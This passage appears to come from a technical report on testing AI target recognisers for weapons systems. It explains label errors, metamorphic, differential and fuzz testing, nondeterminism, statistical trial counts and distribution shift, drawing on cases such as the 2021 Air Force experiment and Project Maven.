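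If the true error is *e* and the label error is *l*, the measured error is *m* = *e* + *l* − 2*el*. A tester who knows *l* can solve for the true error, *e* = (*m* − *l*)/(1 − 2*l*), which gives 2 percent in the example. But the correction works only if the errors are independent, which they often are not.

For example, the analysts who labelled the training images may have regularly labelled self-propelled howitzers, which also have tracks and a turret, as tanks. The recogniser learns to make the same mistake. If the same analysts label the test set, the outputs and labels will agree on the howitzers, and both will be wrong. The next table keeps the recogniser's 200 errors and the 300 wrong labels but varies the overlap between them.

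| Images where both are wrong | Recorded errors | Measured error |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (independent errors) | 488 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 300 | 3.0% |
| 150 | 200 | 2.0% |
| 200 | 100 | 1.0% |

In the last row, a recogniser with 200 faults appears to have 100 and scores better than a perfect recogniser would. The third row happens to give the true rate, although most of the errors recorded there are mistakes in the labels.

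Testers often recheck only the images where output and label differ. This works well when output errors and label errors are independent, because it finds 194 of the 200 true errors. If the labels share 150 of those errors, it finds only 50, and the test reports an error rate of 0.5 percent instead of 2 percent. To find shared errors, testers have to recheck a random sample that includes images where output and label agree, preferably against range truth or with analysts who did not label the training data.

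### Metamorphic testing

A *metamorphic relation* is a stated relation between the outputs for two related inputs, and a tester can check it without a label giving the correct answer for either input. Barr and colleagues give the example of a program that computes *e*ˣ. Its results for 0.3 and −0.3 must multiply to 1, and if they do not, allowing for rounding, the program has a fault. Researchers first proposed the method in 1998 as a way of generating tests, according to *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (2026), and it has since become a prominent remedy for the oracle problem.

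For a recogniser, the procedure is:

1. The tester states a change to the image and how the output should respond.
2. The recogniser processes the original image.
3. A program makes the change, and the recogniser processes the new image.
4. Another program compares the two outputs with the stated relation. If they violate it, at least one output is wrong, provided that the relation itself is right.

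One suitable relation is that when a picture is flipped from left to right, the recogniser should report the same classes at mirrored positions. If it reports a tank centred 200 pixels from the left edge of an image 640 pixels wide, it should report the tank 440 pixels from that edge after the flip.

A relation for fog has to be looser, because real fog hides things. *SETA* (2026), a paper on finding faults in systems with several AI components, describes a relation in which artificial fog may remove some detections but must not add any. If the recogniser finds three vehicles in the clear image, finding two in the foggy one is acceptable and finding four is a violation. The fourth vehicle may be real, in which case the recogniser missed it in the clear image.

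A relation is not a valid test if the change to the input alters the right answer. Suppose a tester adds a red cross to the side of a truck, treats this as a small change of colour and requires the same output. If the recogniser has a class for medical vehicles, the output should change, and the test would report a fault in a recogniser that had behaved correctly. The same applies to a white flag added to a group of soldiers if the system's output affects whether it treats them as targets. Using these false failures as training data would do more harm, because it would teach the system to ignore protective signs.

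Changing an input may leave the correct answer the same for one output but alter it for another. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026) gives the example of a recogniser, which should find the same objects when a video is played backwards. If the function also reports which way a vehicle is driving, that part of its answer should change.

Exact comparisons can also cause false alarms. *Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* (2025) describes tests for cars that share sensor data. The test program inserts a vehicle into a recorded scene, and the system should detect that vehicle while its other detections stay the same. The tester knows where the inserted vehicle is, much as a tester on a range knows where the targets are. But requiring the other detections to match exactly produces many false alarms, because their positions shift slightly.

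A recogniser can also pass a metamorphic oracle while being wrong, which makes the oracle unsound. For example, a recogniser that answers "not a tank" for every image satisfies both the mirror relation and the fog relation.

### What metamorphic tests find

*Metamorphic Testing for Pose Estimation Systems* (Duran, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) compared metamorphic testing with ordinary labelled tests. The study used MediaPipe Holistic, a widely used system that locates shoulders, hands and other body parts in pictures. One of the two datasets was 835 film images on which people had marked the correct positions. The ordinary test compared the system's output with these marks. The metamorphic test did not use them and instead checked up to 122 variations of rules on image changes such as mirroring, blur, brightness and colour.

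Each test found failures that the other missed. When the team tolerated only tiny errors, the system failed each test on nearly every image. With a larger tolerance and a broad set of rules, it failed the metamorphic test on more images than the ordinary test. For 697 of the 835 images, at least one change caused the system to find a person in the original or the altered image, but not both.

This comparison favours the metamorphic test. An image failed if it broke any one of many rules, and some of the changes were severe, such as cutting the resolution to a tenth. The ordinary test used only the unaltered pictures, so it could not reveal a failure caused by blur. The team could have reused the marks on the blurred pictures, where the correct positions are the same, and compared the methods on equal terms. The results do show that the system is sensitive to changes that the original test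 set left out. They also include a clear example of unsoundness. Every picture contained a person, yet the rules counted the system's behaviour as consistent when it found nobody in either version.

*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) also reports a manual check of 967 violations, which found that 62 percent were true faults. The most common cause of false alarms was a problem with the changed input, as in the red cross example. Labelled tests found more faults overall, but the metamorphic tests found some that the labelled ones missed. The researchers sampled equally from every combination of model, task and relation, so a tester should not expect the same percentage among all violations, and images may give a different figure. The result is still a good reason to have someone check a sample of violations before reporting a fault rate.

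Labelled and metamorphic tests therefore work best together. Testers need labels to measure a detection rate, but they can use metamorphic relations to find, with little effort, which changes in conditions deserve more labelled images. The altered images must still look enough like real ones. Marijan and Gotlieb report that images made by DeepTest, an early tool that changed contrast and scale and added blur, were not realistic enough for testing real-world systems.

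### Differential testing

In *differential testing*, testers give the same input to two or more systems built for the same task and investigate any differences in their outputs. The Department of Defense's manual lists it among the advanced methods that operational tests of AI should draw on. An army might commission separate recognisers from two contractors, run both on 10,000 unlabelled images and send analysts only the images on which the recognisers disagree. If the recognisers agree on 9,500, the analysts have 500 to examine.

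Comparing two models' answers does not reveal errors on images where both give the same wrong answer. Suppose that each model is wrong on 4 percent of 10,000 images and that there are two possible answers. If their errors are independent, the models disagree on 768 images and are both wrong on only 16. If they share half their errors, they disagree on 400 and are both wrong on 200. The second pair looks more reliable because the models disagree less, although each model is wrong just as often.

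Guerriero (2020), in *Reliability Evaluation of ML systems, the oracle problem*, measured the error of a majority-vote oracle in a small experiment on handwritten digits. He tested a neural network on 20,000 images in each of five runs, judging its answers by the majority vote of that network and two others. When all three gave different answers, he counted the tested network as correct. The network was right about 96.0 percent of the time according to the real labels, but about 98.6 percent according to the vote. The vote therefore produced a count of about 290 failures per run when there were about 800.

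Guerriero also built an oracle from rules, most of which came from the training data and from patterns in the network's earlier mistakes. This one underestimated reliability, putting it at about 92 percent. He prefers an underestimate, which is sensible when deciding whether a weapon is safe to field, though it can lead an army to reject a system that meets its requirement. Two of his rules also relied on knowing whether the digit was below 5, which is part of the correct answer and would not be available to testers for unlabelled images.

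Separate teams can still make the same errors. Marijan and Gotlieb, citing a 1986 paper by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, note that different implementations of the same program can contain the same errors. Shared training data makes this more likely for recognisers, since two contractors may both deliver a model that has learned to identify tanks by the grass under them.

Agreement between two models trained on similar data is some evidence that their answer does not depend on one model's random seed or design. It does not show that the answer is right, that either model based its answer on the vehicle in the image rather than the background, or that the labels they learned from were correct. Testers can learn more from agreement if the models were trained on images that different people collected and labelled, or if they use different sensors.

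Liem and Panichella used disagreement to look for faulty labels, running four well-known models on 50,000 ImageNet pictures. For 2,269 of these, or 4.5 percent, none of the four models included the official label among its five best guesses. The researchers also calculated how evenly each model spread its probability over the classes, using the Shannon entropy *H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*. This is 0 if the model is certain of one class and 1 if it divides its probability equally between two. If several models confidently agree on an answer that differs from the label, the label is worth checking. But all four models had learned from the same training images, so some of the 2,269 may be mistakes the models share, and a person has to look at each picture to find out.

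### Fuzz testing

*Fuzz testing* means giving a program large numbers of random or unexpected inputs to see whether it breaks. A recogniser might receive half an image, an image of the wrong size, frames in the wrong order or a range reading of minus 50 metres. The oracle is usually implicit. The program must not crash, stop responding or report a probability above 1, and testers can check this without knowing what the image shows.

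This makes fuzzing good at finding faults in the software around the model, such as the code that reads the camera, but poor at finding wrong classifications. If a recogniser labels random noise "tank" without crashing, the test passes unless someone adds a rule for that case. Having people check the outputs does not help much either, because arbitrary inputs take longer to understand and judge than realistic ones, as Barr and colleagues point out.

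Testers can combine fuzzing with metamorphic relations, as *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* proposes for ordinary software. A program then generates many altered inputs and checks whether the stated relation holds for each, so it can detect wrong answers as well as crashes. Marijan and Gotlieb describe a similar tool for neural networks, DeepHunter, which alters images in ways that should preserve their meaning. They add that fuzzing cannot guarantee reaching any particular test objective. For example, a million random changes may never produce an image of a tank under a camouflage net.

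### When the oracle is faulty

The scoring software can also be wrong. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) reports a case in τ-bench, a benchmark for AI agents that carry out tasks for simulated users by changing a database. The oracle compares the database at the end of a run with the state a correct solution would have produced. To find that state, it resets the database and carries out the correct solution, but it does not restore the agent's version afterwards.

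The benchmark's own software is unaffected because it has already recorded the agent's result. Chen's software scored each run later, when the database contained the correct solution, so it gave credit to agents that had failed. It counted 4,194 databases as correct across 4,320 runs. When Chen replayed the agents' actions on a clean copy, only 2,883 were correct, and the overall success rate fell from 94.3 to 65.5 percent. Individual agents lost between 24 and 34 points, and a different agent came first.

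The fault lay in how the two pieces of software worked together, and it could occur even if each returned correct values on its own. A similar fault can arise in weapons tests when one organisation supplies the range log and another supplies the scoring program.

Chen also developed eight checks for oracles and tested them by inserting seven kinds of fault, such as making the oracle pass everything. The checks caught 54 of the 57 faulty versions that could be told apart from a correct one, and raised no false alarm on the repaired oracle. Chen designed these faults, so the detection rate for unplanned ones may be lower. The method also did not transfer to a second benchmark built by other people.

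Several of the checks would be cheap to adapt for a test range:

- An empty list of detections must score a detection rate of zero.
- The range log, submitted as if it were the recogniser's output, must get a perfect score.
- Scoring the same run twice, or scoring several runs in a different order, must give the same results.

These checks test the scoring program, not the log. A log that lists a truck as a tank still gets a perfect score when compared with itself. To find the mistake, someone has to compare the log with photographs or with the vehicles on the range.

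## Repeated trials and unstable results

In a test, a camera-based recogniser might correctly label a parked tank, then label it a truck a minute later with no visible change in the scene. Engineers often call this nondeterminism, but they use the word for four different things, and freezing the software after testing does not remove all of them.

| Source of variation | What happens | Does freezing the software remove it? |
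|---|---|---|
| Training | The same data and code produce a different model each time. | Yes, until someone trains the model again |
| Computation | The same model gives different outputs for the same image. | Only if the processor, supporting software and settings also stay the same |
| Sensitivity | A tiny change in the image changes the output sharply. | No |
| Environment | Light, weather, background or target differ between trials. | No |

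### Models that differ between training runs

A network usually starts training with random weights and processes its training images in random order. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, removed this randomness and changed a single weight in one of two identical networks. When they made the change early in training, the two became clearly different models. The same change later in training had no such effect, and networks already trained on other data were far more stable. Fixing the random seed can therefore make a run repeatable, but a small change to the data or code may still produce a different model.

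The seed often has only a small effect on accuracy. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, trained 60,000 networks on the same small photographs, varying only the seed. Their accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points, and the best and worst were 1.4 points apart. Most of this variation came from which images happened to be in the test set. When Jordan split the test set in half, the best quarter of the networks on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other. The real differences between networks were larger when the test images came from a different source than the training images, which fits the results of D'Amour and colleagues.

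Systems that also locate objects can be just as stable. *NIF* (2026) reports a standard deviation of at most 0.105 points over four runs on aerial images, and *Order Matters* (2026) reports 0.06 to 0.15 points over three runs on everyday photographs. Both used large training sets. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) adapted detectors to new tasks from a few examples, and the standard deviation averaged 28 percent of the mean score and was around 40 percent for thermal images. These figures are rough because each task had only three runs. Still, an army with only a few pictures of a new enemy vehicle is closer to this case than to the other two.

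The Department of Defense tells testers to allow for this variation when they plan operational tests. Freezing one model removes the variation from the fielded system, but the test results then apply to that model and not to the method that produced it.

### Different answers from the same file

A computer normally gives the same answer each time it runs the same model on the same image. Differences appear when the processor or supporting software changes, because computers round after each addition, so the order of addition can affect the total. With three significant figures, adding 4 to 1000 twice gives 1000, because each sum rounds back to 1000. Adding 4 + 4 first and then 1000 gives 1008, which rounds to 1010. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) explains that different designs of graphics processor (GPU) may add the same numbers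 in different orders. The resulting small differences in scores change the answer only if two classes are nearly tied.

*One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026) measured how often this happens when engineers convert a trained model to run on other software. These conversions often store numbers less precisely so the model fits on a small computer.

| Comparison | Decisions that changed |
|---|---|
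| Same model and software, run again | None |
| Strict conversion at full precision | None in 7,854 images |
| "Full precision" with one converter's default settings | Up to 0.11% |
| 16-bit numbers | Up to 0.33% |
| Two 8-bit versions made by the same recipe | 3.4% and 4.2%, for two models |

The 8-bit versions differed because the recipe uses a sample of images to decide how to round, and each version had its own sample of 256. If a weapons programme tests a model on a workstation and then compresses it for a missile's computer, the compression may therefore change one in 25 of the model's answers.

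*Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment* (2026) found a similar effect in language models that make decisions for drones. The researchers ran the same files with the same prompts and seeds on a Mac and on a board small enough for a drone to carry. Overall scores were close, but some answers differed. For each model, they repeated 20 of the questions with differing answers three times on each computer, and every disagreement recurred. Each computer gave consistent answers, so repeating the test on the Mac alone would not have revealed the differences.

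*Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest figures. Moving a medical language model from one GPU to two changed its output on 25 to 46 percent of questions, depending on the dataset. These rates probably overstate the risk for a recogniser, which picks one class. A language model builds its answer word by word, so one early difference can change everything after it. Some programs also draw random numbers on purpose, as language models do when they choose words.

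Such differences can occur even when the model file is frozen. *DiFR* (2025) notes that engineers can remove much of the variation with special routines, provided that the model, the software that runs it and the device all stay the same. A recogniser's results also depend on how the camera processes images. *Edge AI Deployment Beyond Models* (2026) cites an experiment with mobile phones in which 14 to 17 percent of images were classified differently on at least one phone model, partly because the phones compressed and processed pictures differently. The Department of Defense's manual says testers should consider the effects of compression and conversion. The simplest precaution is to run the final test on the computer and camera that the weapon will carry.

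### Small changes in the image and large ones in the world

A model that always gives the same output for the same image can still appear random in the field, because a camera never records exactly the same image twice. *Delving into Cascaded Instability* (2025) describes a system that removes haze from images and then looks for objects. A slight change in the density of the haze made the system miss a car it had previously detected. In video, engineers call a brief loss like this *detector flicker*. *Albireo* (2026) attributes these losses, which occur while the object is still visible, to partial obstruction, motion blur and changes in light or scale.

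*Understanding Temporal Semantic Stability in Open-Vocabulary UAV Perception through Metric 3D Fusion* (2026) measured flicker in the labels that software gave to each pixel of drone video. Between one sampled frame and the next, 16 to 29 percent of pixels changed label, depending on the method. The drone's own movement caused some of these changes, but correcting for it in a separate comparison of five scenes lowered one method's rate only from 30 to 26 percent.

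Sensitivity can also vary greatly between models with similar accuracy. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten networks to read handwritten digits, changing only the random seed. All were about 99.5 percent accurate. For each of 100 images, a program tried to prove that no change to the pixels within a small limit could alter the network's answer. At one limit, it succeeded for 54 percent of images on average, with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points between networks. The program had five minutes per image, so some networks may have been harder to analyse rather than less robust. Even so, accuracy did not predict which networks the program could prove robust on more images.

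Larger changes in the environment affect every weapon, but they can affect a recogniser severely. *AegisBench* (2026) tested detectors that look for people in aerial search-and-rescue pictures. As the researchers degraded the images with low light, blur and other effects, one detector's recall fell from 0.89 to 0.00. Until recall reached zero, the boxes it drew around the people it still found stayed fairly accurate. An operator would have seen good detections become rarer, with no sign of how many people the detector had missed.

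Testers can separate these causes by changing one thing at a time. Replaying a recording on the same computer checks the computation, and replaying it on the weapon's computer checks the conversion. Comparing results from consecutive frames of a motionless scene shows sensitivity to small changes, and a new pass on another day adds the effects of a changed environment.

### One pass, one failure

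One wrong answer was enough to reject the Patriot's clock conversion routine, because a programmer could trace the error and correct it. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, points out that nobody can repair a network this way. A buyer may also accept a recogniser that is wrong on one image in 10,000, although a tester who looks long enough will find such an image.

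A single pass is weak evidence because even a recogniser that fails 40 percent of the time passes six trials out of ten. At 95 percent confidence, one pass shows only that the failure rate is below 95 percent, and one failure shows only that it is above 5 percent. The failure is evidence against a claimed failure rate of 1 percent, but it does not show whether the recogniser fails once in 15 trials or every time.

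### How many failure-free trials are enough

Suppose each trial fails with probability *p*, and the outcome of one trial does not affect another. The probability of passing one trial is 1 − *p*, so the probability of passing *n* trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim a failure rate below *p* with 95 percent confidence, testers need enough trials that a system with a rate of *p* would pass them all at most 5 percent of the time:

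(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − *p*), which is negative and therefore reverses the inequality, gives

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

For *p* = 0.01 this is −2.9957 / −0.01005, or 298.07, which rounds up to 299 trials.

| Claimed failure rate | Trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 |
| Below 5% | 59 |
| Below 1% | 299 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 |

For small rates, *n* is roughly 3 divided by *p*, and *p* is roughly 3 divided by *n*. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* found no changed decisions in 7,854 images, so its upper limit on the rate of changed decisions is 3/7,854, or about 0.04 percent. The Excalibur shell's required reliability of 90 percent corresponds to the first row, so 29 shots without a failure would demonstrate it. A recogniser that may misclassify an ambulance as a tank will need a much lower maximum error rate, and how low is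 partly a legal question.

The 95 percent describes the test procedure, not the probability that the recogniser is good enough. The procedure also rejects many good systems. A recogniser with a true failure rate of 0.2 percent, one-fifth of the 1 percent limit, has only a 55 percent chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. If testers allow one failure, they need 473 trials to support the same claim, but this recogniser's chance of passing rises to about 76 percent.

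The trials also have to be a random sample of the conditions of use, so replaying one recording 299 times counts as one trial. In *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), three runs of a model that answers questions about video and images gave scores that varied by less than half a point on each of the five tasks measured. The researchers warn against treating this variation as the uncertainty of the scores, because most of that uncertainty comes from the choice of test items, which was the same in every run.

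### A thousand frames from ten flights

Suppose a drone flies past a tank ten times and records 100 frames on each pass, and the recogniser finds the tank in all 1,000 frames. Frames from the same pass share sunlight, background and viewing angle, so if the recogniser finds the tank in one frame, it will probably find it in the next. The formula would support a failure rate below 0.3 percent only if the 1,000 frames were independent trials.

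Statisticians express this with the correlation *ρ* between two results from the same pass. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if all frames from a pass always succeed or fail together. Let each result have variance *σ*². The variance of the sum of *m* results from one pass is then

*mσ*² + *m*(*m* − 1)*ρσ*²

The first term is what independent results would give. The second comes from the *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs of frames, each of which adds *ρσ*². Dividing the sum by *mσ*² gives the *design effect*:

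design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

With 100 frames per pass and a within-pass correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5. The 1,000 frames are therefore equivalent to 1,000/50.5, or about 20, independent trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.3 percent to about 14 percent.

| Passes | Frames per pass | Total frames | Equivalent independent trials |
|---|---|---|---|
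| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 20 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 20 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 182 |

A faster camera therefore barely helps, whereas spreading the same number of frames over more passes makes the test about nine times as informative. The passes must also differ from one another, because results from ten flights past the same tank on the same afternoon are correlated too.

The 14 percent is approximate, since the design effect strictly describes the uncertainty of an average. If every frame succeeds, the data have no variation from which to estimate *ρ*, and testers have to take it from earlier trials. The cautious choice is to count each pass as a single trial. Ten successful passes then support only the claim that the failure rate is below 26 percent.

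This kind of dependence is easy to overlook. *Not All Forgetting Is Equal* (2026) compared every pair among ten training runs of an image classifier, 45 pairs in all. Because each run appears in nine pairs, the 45 results are not independent, so the researchers calculated their uncertainty from the ten runs instead.

### What missile testing already covers

Armed forces have long used this arithmetic to decide from samples whether to accept missiles and shells, without expecting every round to work. A test officer could reasonably object that a recogniser with a 2 percent failure rate is no different from a fuze with the same rate.

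The formulas above apply to both. In both cases, testers must also fix the operating conditions in advance and must not count repeated measurements of one event as separate trials. But the same number of successful trials is less reassuring for a recogniser, for two reasons.

The sensitivity described above makes interpolation between test points riskier than it is for Excalibur's ranges. In *AegisBench*, a detector found 202 people both in the original images and in slightly darkened versions. At the next level of darkness it found 8, and at the level after that, none. A tester who had tried only the lightest and darkest versions and drawn a straight line between them would have expected about 101 in the middle. The levels may not be evenly spaced, but the tester could not have predicted such a steep drop from those two results.

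Every copy of a model makes the same errors. If an army fires four shells at a target and each fuze has an independent 5 percent chance of failing, all four fail in about one attack out of 160,000. But if four vehicles with the same recogniser look at the same tank from nearly the same angle, and the recogniser misses 5 percent of such tanks, all four miss it in close to one case out of 20. Putting more vehicles on the test range doesn't help much either, because ten vehicles looking at one tank test ten cameras but only one model.

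In Jordan's experiment, 36 percent of the 60,000 networks classified one image correctly. If an army fielded one of these networks across a fleet, either every system would recognise the object in that image or none would.

Older weapons also have shared faults, such as the Patriot's clock error, but many shell failures come from variations in manufacture, which affect one round at a time. A recogniser's errors come mainly from the model, so they tend to occur together. If they all occur in snow, the recogniser may still meet its overall error limit on the test range, as with the tanks under camouflage nets, but on a snowy day it would fail in every vehicle.

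### Covering combinations of conditions

Testers can seek out such conditions with *combinatorial testing*, which the Department of Defense lists among the methods for operational tests of AI. For five factors with four settings each, 16 well-chosen combinations out of 1,024 include every pair of settings, and 64 include every set of three. If a recogniser always fails when a tank is under a net in snow, testing the 16 combinations will reveal the failure. If it fails only when the sun is also low, testers need the 64 to be sure of covering that case.

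Wiesbrock objects that such a selection ignores how common each condition is, so the results do not give a valid failure rate. In his example, a classifier recognises 95 percent of cats and 85 percent of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94 percent accuracy, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86 percent. A sample that matched Germany's ratio of about four cats to three dogs would give 90.7 percent. Wiesbrock would therefore draw test cases according to how often they occur in use, or weight the results by that frequency afterwards.

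This is right for estimating an average, but combinatorial testing can still be useful for finding faults. Frequencies are also harder to estimate in war than for pets, because the enemy chooses some of them. If a recogniser finds 95 percent of tanks in the open and 60 percent under nets, it finds 91.5 percent overall when one tank in ten has a net, and 77.5 percent when half do. Reporting the two rates separately makes more sense, because commanders can then recalculate the average as the enemy adapts.

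Estimating a separate failure rate for each condition takes many more trials. Spreading 299 failure-free trials over 16 conditions leaves about 19 for each, enough to claim a failure rate below roughly 15 percent in any one of them. Showing a rate below 1 percent in every condition would take 4,784 failure-free trials, 299 for each. Even then, the result assumes that the failure rate is uniform within each condition. Wiesbrock recommends dividing conditions into classes until this is true, but concedes that testers can hardly do so systematically.

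### Stopping early

A *sequential test* saves trials by letting the results decide when to stop. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the standard version during the Second World War. Suppose an army wants to accept a recogniser with a failure rate of 0.1 percent and reject one with a rate of 1 percent, with at most about a 5 percent chance of either mistake. After each trial, testers update a ratio that compares how well the two rates explain the results so far:

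1. The ratio starts at 1.
2. A pass multiplies it by 0.99/0.999, or about 0.991.
3. A failure multiplies it by 0.01/0.001, or 10.
4. Testers accept the recogniser when the ratio falls to 1/19 and reject it when the ratio reaches 19. These limits come from the two 5 percent risks, since 0.95/0.05 = 19.

The recogniser passes after 326 trials if it has no failures, or after 581 if it has one. The test rejects it if a second failure occurs within the first 185 trials. On average, the test takes about 420 trials for the good recogniser and 250 for the bad one. A fixed-length test needs 628 trials to meet the same limits on both risks.

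The army has to set the stopping rule before the first trial. A tester who stops when the results look good will accept too many bad systems. The calculation also assumes that trials are independent, so frames from one pass cannot count as separate trials. And it assumes that the model stays the same, so if the contractor retrains it after a failure, the count restarts from zero.

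## Known targets in untested conditions

A recogniser can miss a tank even if it was trained on thousands of pictures of that type. The tank may be at an angle that no training picture shows or half hidden behind a wall, or it may have extra armour or snow on it. These are cases of *distribution shift*, a difference between the data used to train or test a system and the data it receives in use.

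If *x* is an image and *y* is the class of the object in it, the probability of meeting the two together is

*p*(*x*, *y*) = *p*(*y*) × *p*(*x* | *y*)

Here *p*(*y*) is how common the class is, and *p*(*x* | *y*) is how likely an object of that class is to produce that image. If tanks merely become rarer, only *p*(*y*) changes. The detection rate and false-alarm rate stay the same, and a tester can calculate in advance how far precision will fall. Snow changes *p*(*x* | *y*), because tanks now look different, and both rates can then move by an amount that no formula predicts. (Objects of a class that the recogniser never learned are a separate problem.)

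### Standard and extended operating conditions

Radar researchers have long had a way to test for this. The radar that produced the MSTAR images builds each one from echoes collected along an aircraft's flight path. Plates and corners on a vehicle reflect strongly in some directions and hardly at all in others, so the bright points in a tank's image can shift or vanish when the radar beam points down more steeply. An open hatch or an added fuel drum can also change them.

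In the usual MSTAR experiment, developers train on images taken with the radar pointed 17 degrees below the horizontal, then test on images taken at 15 degrees. Researchers call these *standard operating conditions*. *Extended operating conditions* involve a larger change, such as an angle of 30 degrees or a T-72 tank with different equipment from the one in the training images. By the mid-2010s, neural networks correctly classified about 99 percent of images in the standard test, and usually somewhat fewer at 30 degrees.

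The standard test images differ from the training images by only two degrees, so the test nearly repeats the training set. The ground around the vehicles also makes them easier to recognize. The extended score is better evidence about performance on a new battlefield, but it covers only the changes, mostly made one at a time, that the Air Force happened to include when it collected the images in the 1990s.

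The Department of Defense warns in its guidebook that test data can be too similar to the training data or too different from it. If the test data is too similar, the result does not apply to conditions outside the training set. If it is too different, the model may fail without showing the testers much about why. Testers can avoid both problems by testing in steps, for instance at 20, 25, 30 and 45 degrees, to find roughly where performance starts to fall.

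### The US Air Force experiment of 2021

An Air Force experiment shows how little a test reveals when several conditions change at once. Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described it in December 2021. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* is the main public account, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Radar Sweep* (2021) listed it on 13 December. The Air Force first used an experimental recogniser to find one surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor with a slanted view. It then used the recogniser to find several missiles in data from a different sensor, which viewed them from almost directly above.

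Simpson said that the recogniser was then right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", while its confidence in its answers was 90 percent. The 90 percent in the headline was therefore the system's estimate of how likely it was to be right, not a success rate.

A recogniser's confidence is *calibrated* if it matches how often its answers are correct. Out of 100 answers given with 90 percent confidence, about 90 should be right, but here about 25 were. An army's rule that operators ignore any answer with a confidence below 80 percent would have let most of these wrong answers through. Like the eye-disease models used with a new type of camera, a recogniser can be well calibrated in familiar conditions and poorly calibrated in others.

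The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so Defense One's description of the change as a "subtle tweak" is hard to accept. It is also unclear from the account which of the three caused the failure. Testing all eight combinations of old and new settings, with a set of images for each, could separate the effects. Simpson gave no sample size and no accuracy figure for the original conditions, so the case shows a severe failure but not how much accuracy dropped.

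He blamed the training data. Defense One also cites Missy Cummings, a former Navy aviator, who describes the same cause, too many images from one angle and too few from others. Armed forces often have plenty of overhead imagery but little else, and they can't photograph Russian or Chinese missiles from every side the way a car company can photograph pedestrians.

### Project Maven in the snow

Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video, has encountered such changes in war. According to Bloomberg figures cited in the Kyiv Independent article *NYT* (York, 2024), soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time. Maven's software did so closer to 60 percent of the time, falling to 30 percent in snow.

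The account does not give the soldiers' rate in snow. If they also did much worse in snow, part of the drop is because snowy pictures are hard for anyone. The account also leaves unclear whether the 60 percent includes snowy images. If it does, and a fifth of the images showed snow, the rate in other conditions was 67.5 percent.

Other public figures for Maven use different measures, so they do not form a trend:

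| Setting | Reported result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Drone video in the Middle East, a week into the first trials | About 80% accuracy for people, vehicles and types of building | Trajectory Magazine |
| Test by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, reported in 2021 | 44% precision for the software alone | Air & Space Forces Magazine |
| The Philippines | 30% accuracy or lower | The Wire China |
| Ukraine, before retraining | "Detection scores" of 10 to 30% | The Wire China |

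The first figure comes from Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that in the 2021 test, human analysts alone reached about 85 percent, and analysts exceeded 95 percent when the software showed them where to look. Software that performs poorly on its own can therefore still help people, at least in the conditions of that test.

The last two figures come from an interview that Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the project, gave to The Wire China. She said that models good enough for the desert performed far worse in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was mostly green. In Ukraine, they failed to recognise tanks or objects in snow, and could not identify tanks that had lost their turrets. The Pentagon then gathered satellite images of Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv and had its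 contractors retrain the models. Scores began to recover, but Manson gave no final figure and stressed that the work took time, which an army may not have in the first days of a war.

A large effort to collect pictures of Chinese ships began in 2023, and Maven's software eventually recognised a Chinese destroyer in a demonstration. But more data did not solve every problem. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that spray on the lens of a small drone boat could interrupt the tracking of a ship.

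The 18th Airborne Corps looks for such problems through regular exercises. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes a 90-day cycle of development and testing, during which soldiers noticed that performance fell as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it. According to AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps' 'Tricky' AI Journey*, the corps compares each round with a baseline from 2020. Its deputy commander, who gave the system a "C", described analysts confirming the software's reports of tanks. Checking only those reports would measure precision but overlook the tanks that the software missed, which are a large part of the problem in snow.

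### Describing a domain of use

Testers can look for missing conditions before a war does it for them. They first need a description of the *domain of use*, the range of circumstances in which an army intends to use the recogniser. Wiesbrock proposes a method, with obstacle detection for driverless trains as his example:

1. Experts list the objects in the domain, their properties and the relations between them. Computer scientists call such a description an *ontology*.
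2. They give each setting of a property its own probability, such as a 10 percent chance of snow on the ground.
3. They describe how properties depend on one another, for instance that low temperatures make snow more likely.
4. A program combines this information into one probability model for the whole domain.
5. Testers draw test cases from the model.

The third step matters because the separate probabilities of two conditions don't determine how often they occur together. Suppose there is snow on 10 percent of days and thick cloud on 40 percent. Both could then occur on anywhere from 0 to 10 percent of days. They coincide on 4 percent of days if they are independent, but on 8 percent if 80 percent of snowy days have thick cloud. In the second case, a sample of 1,000 test images should contain about 80 with both conditions, instead of the 40 expected under independence.

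Asking experts for the probability of every combination of settings is impractical, because even five properties with four settings each would take 1,023 separate numbers. Giving each property its own probabilities takes only 15 numbers, plus the rules for how the properties depend on one another.

But the model is only as complete as the experts' list. If they list only desert conditions, a test can cover the whole model without including any images of snow.

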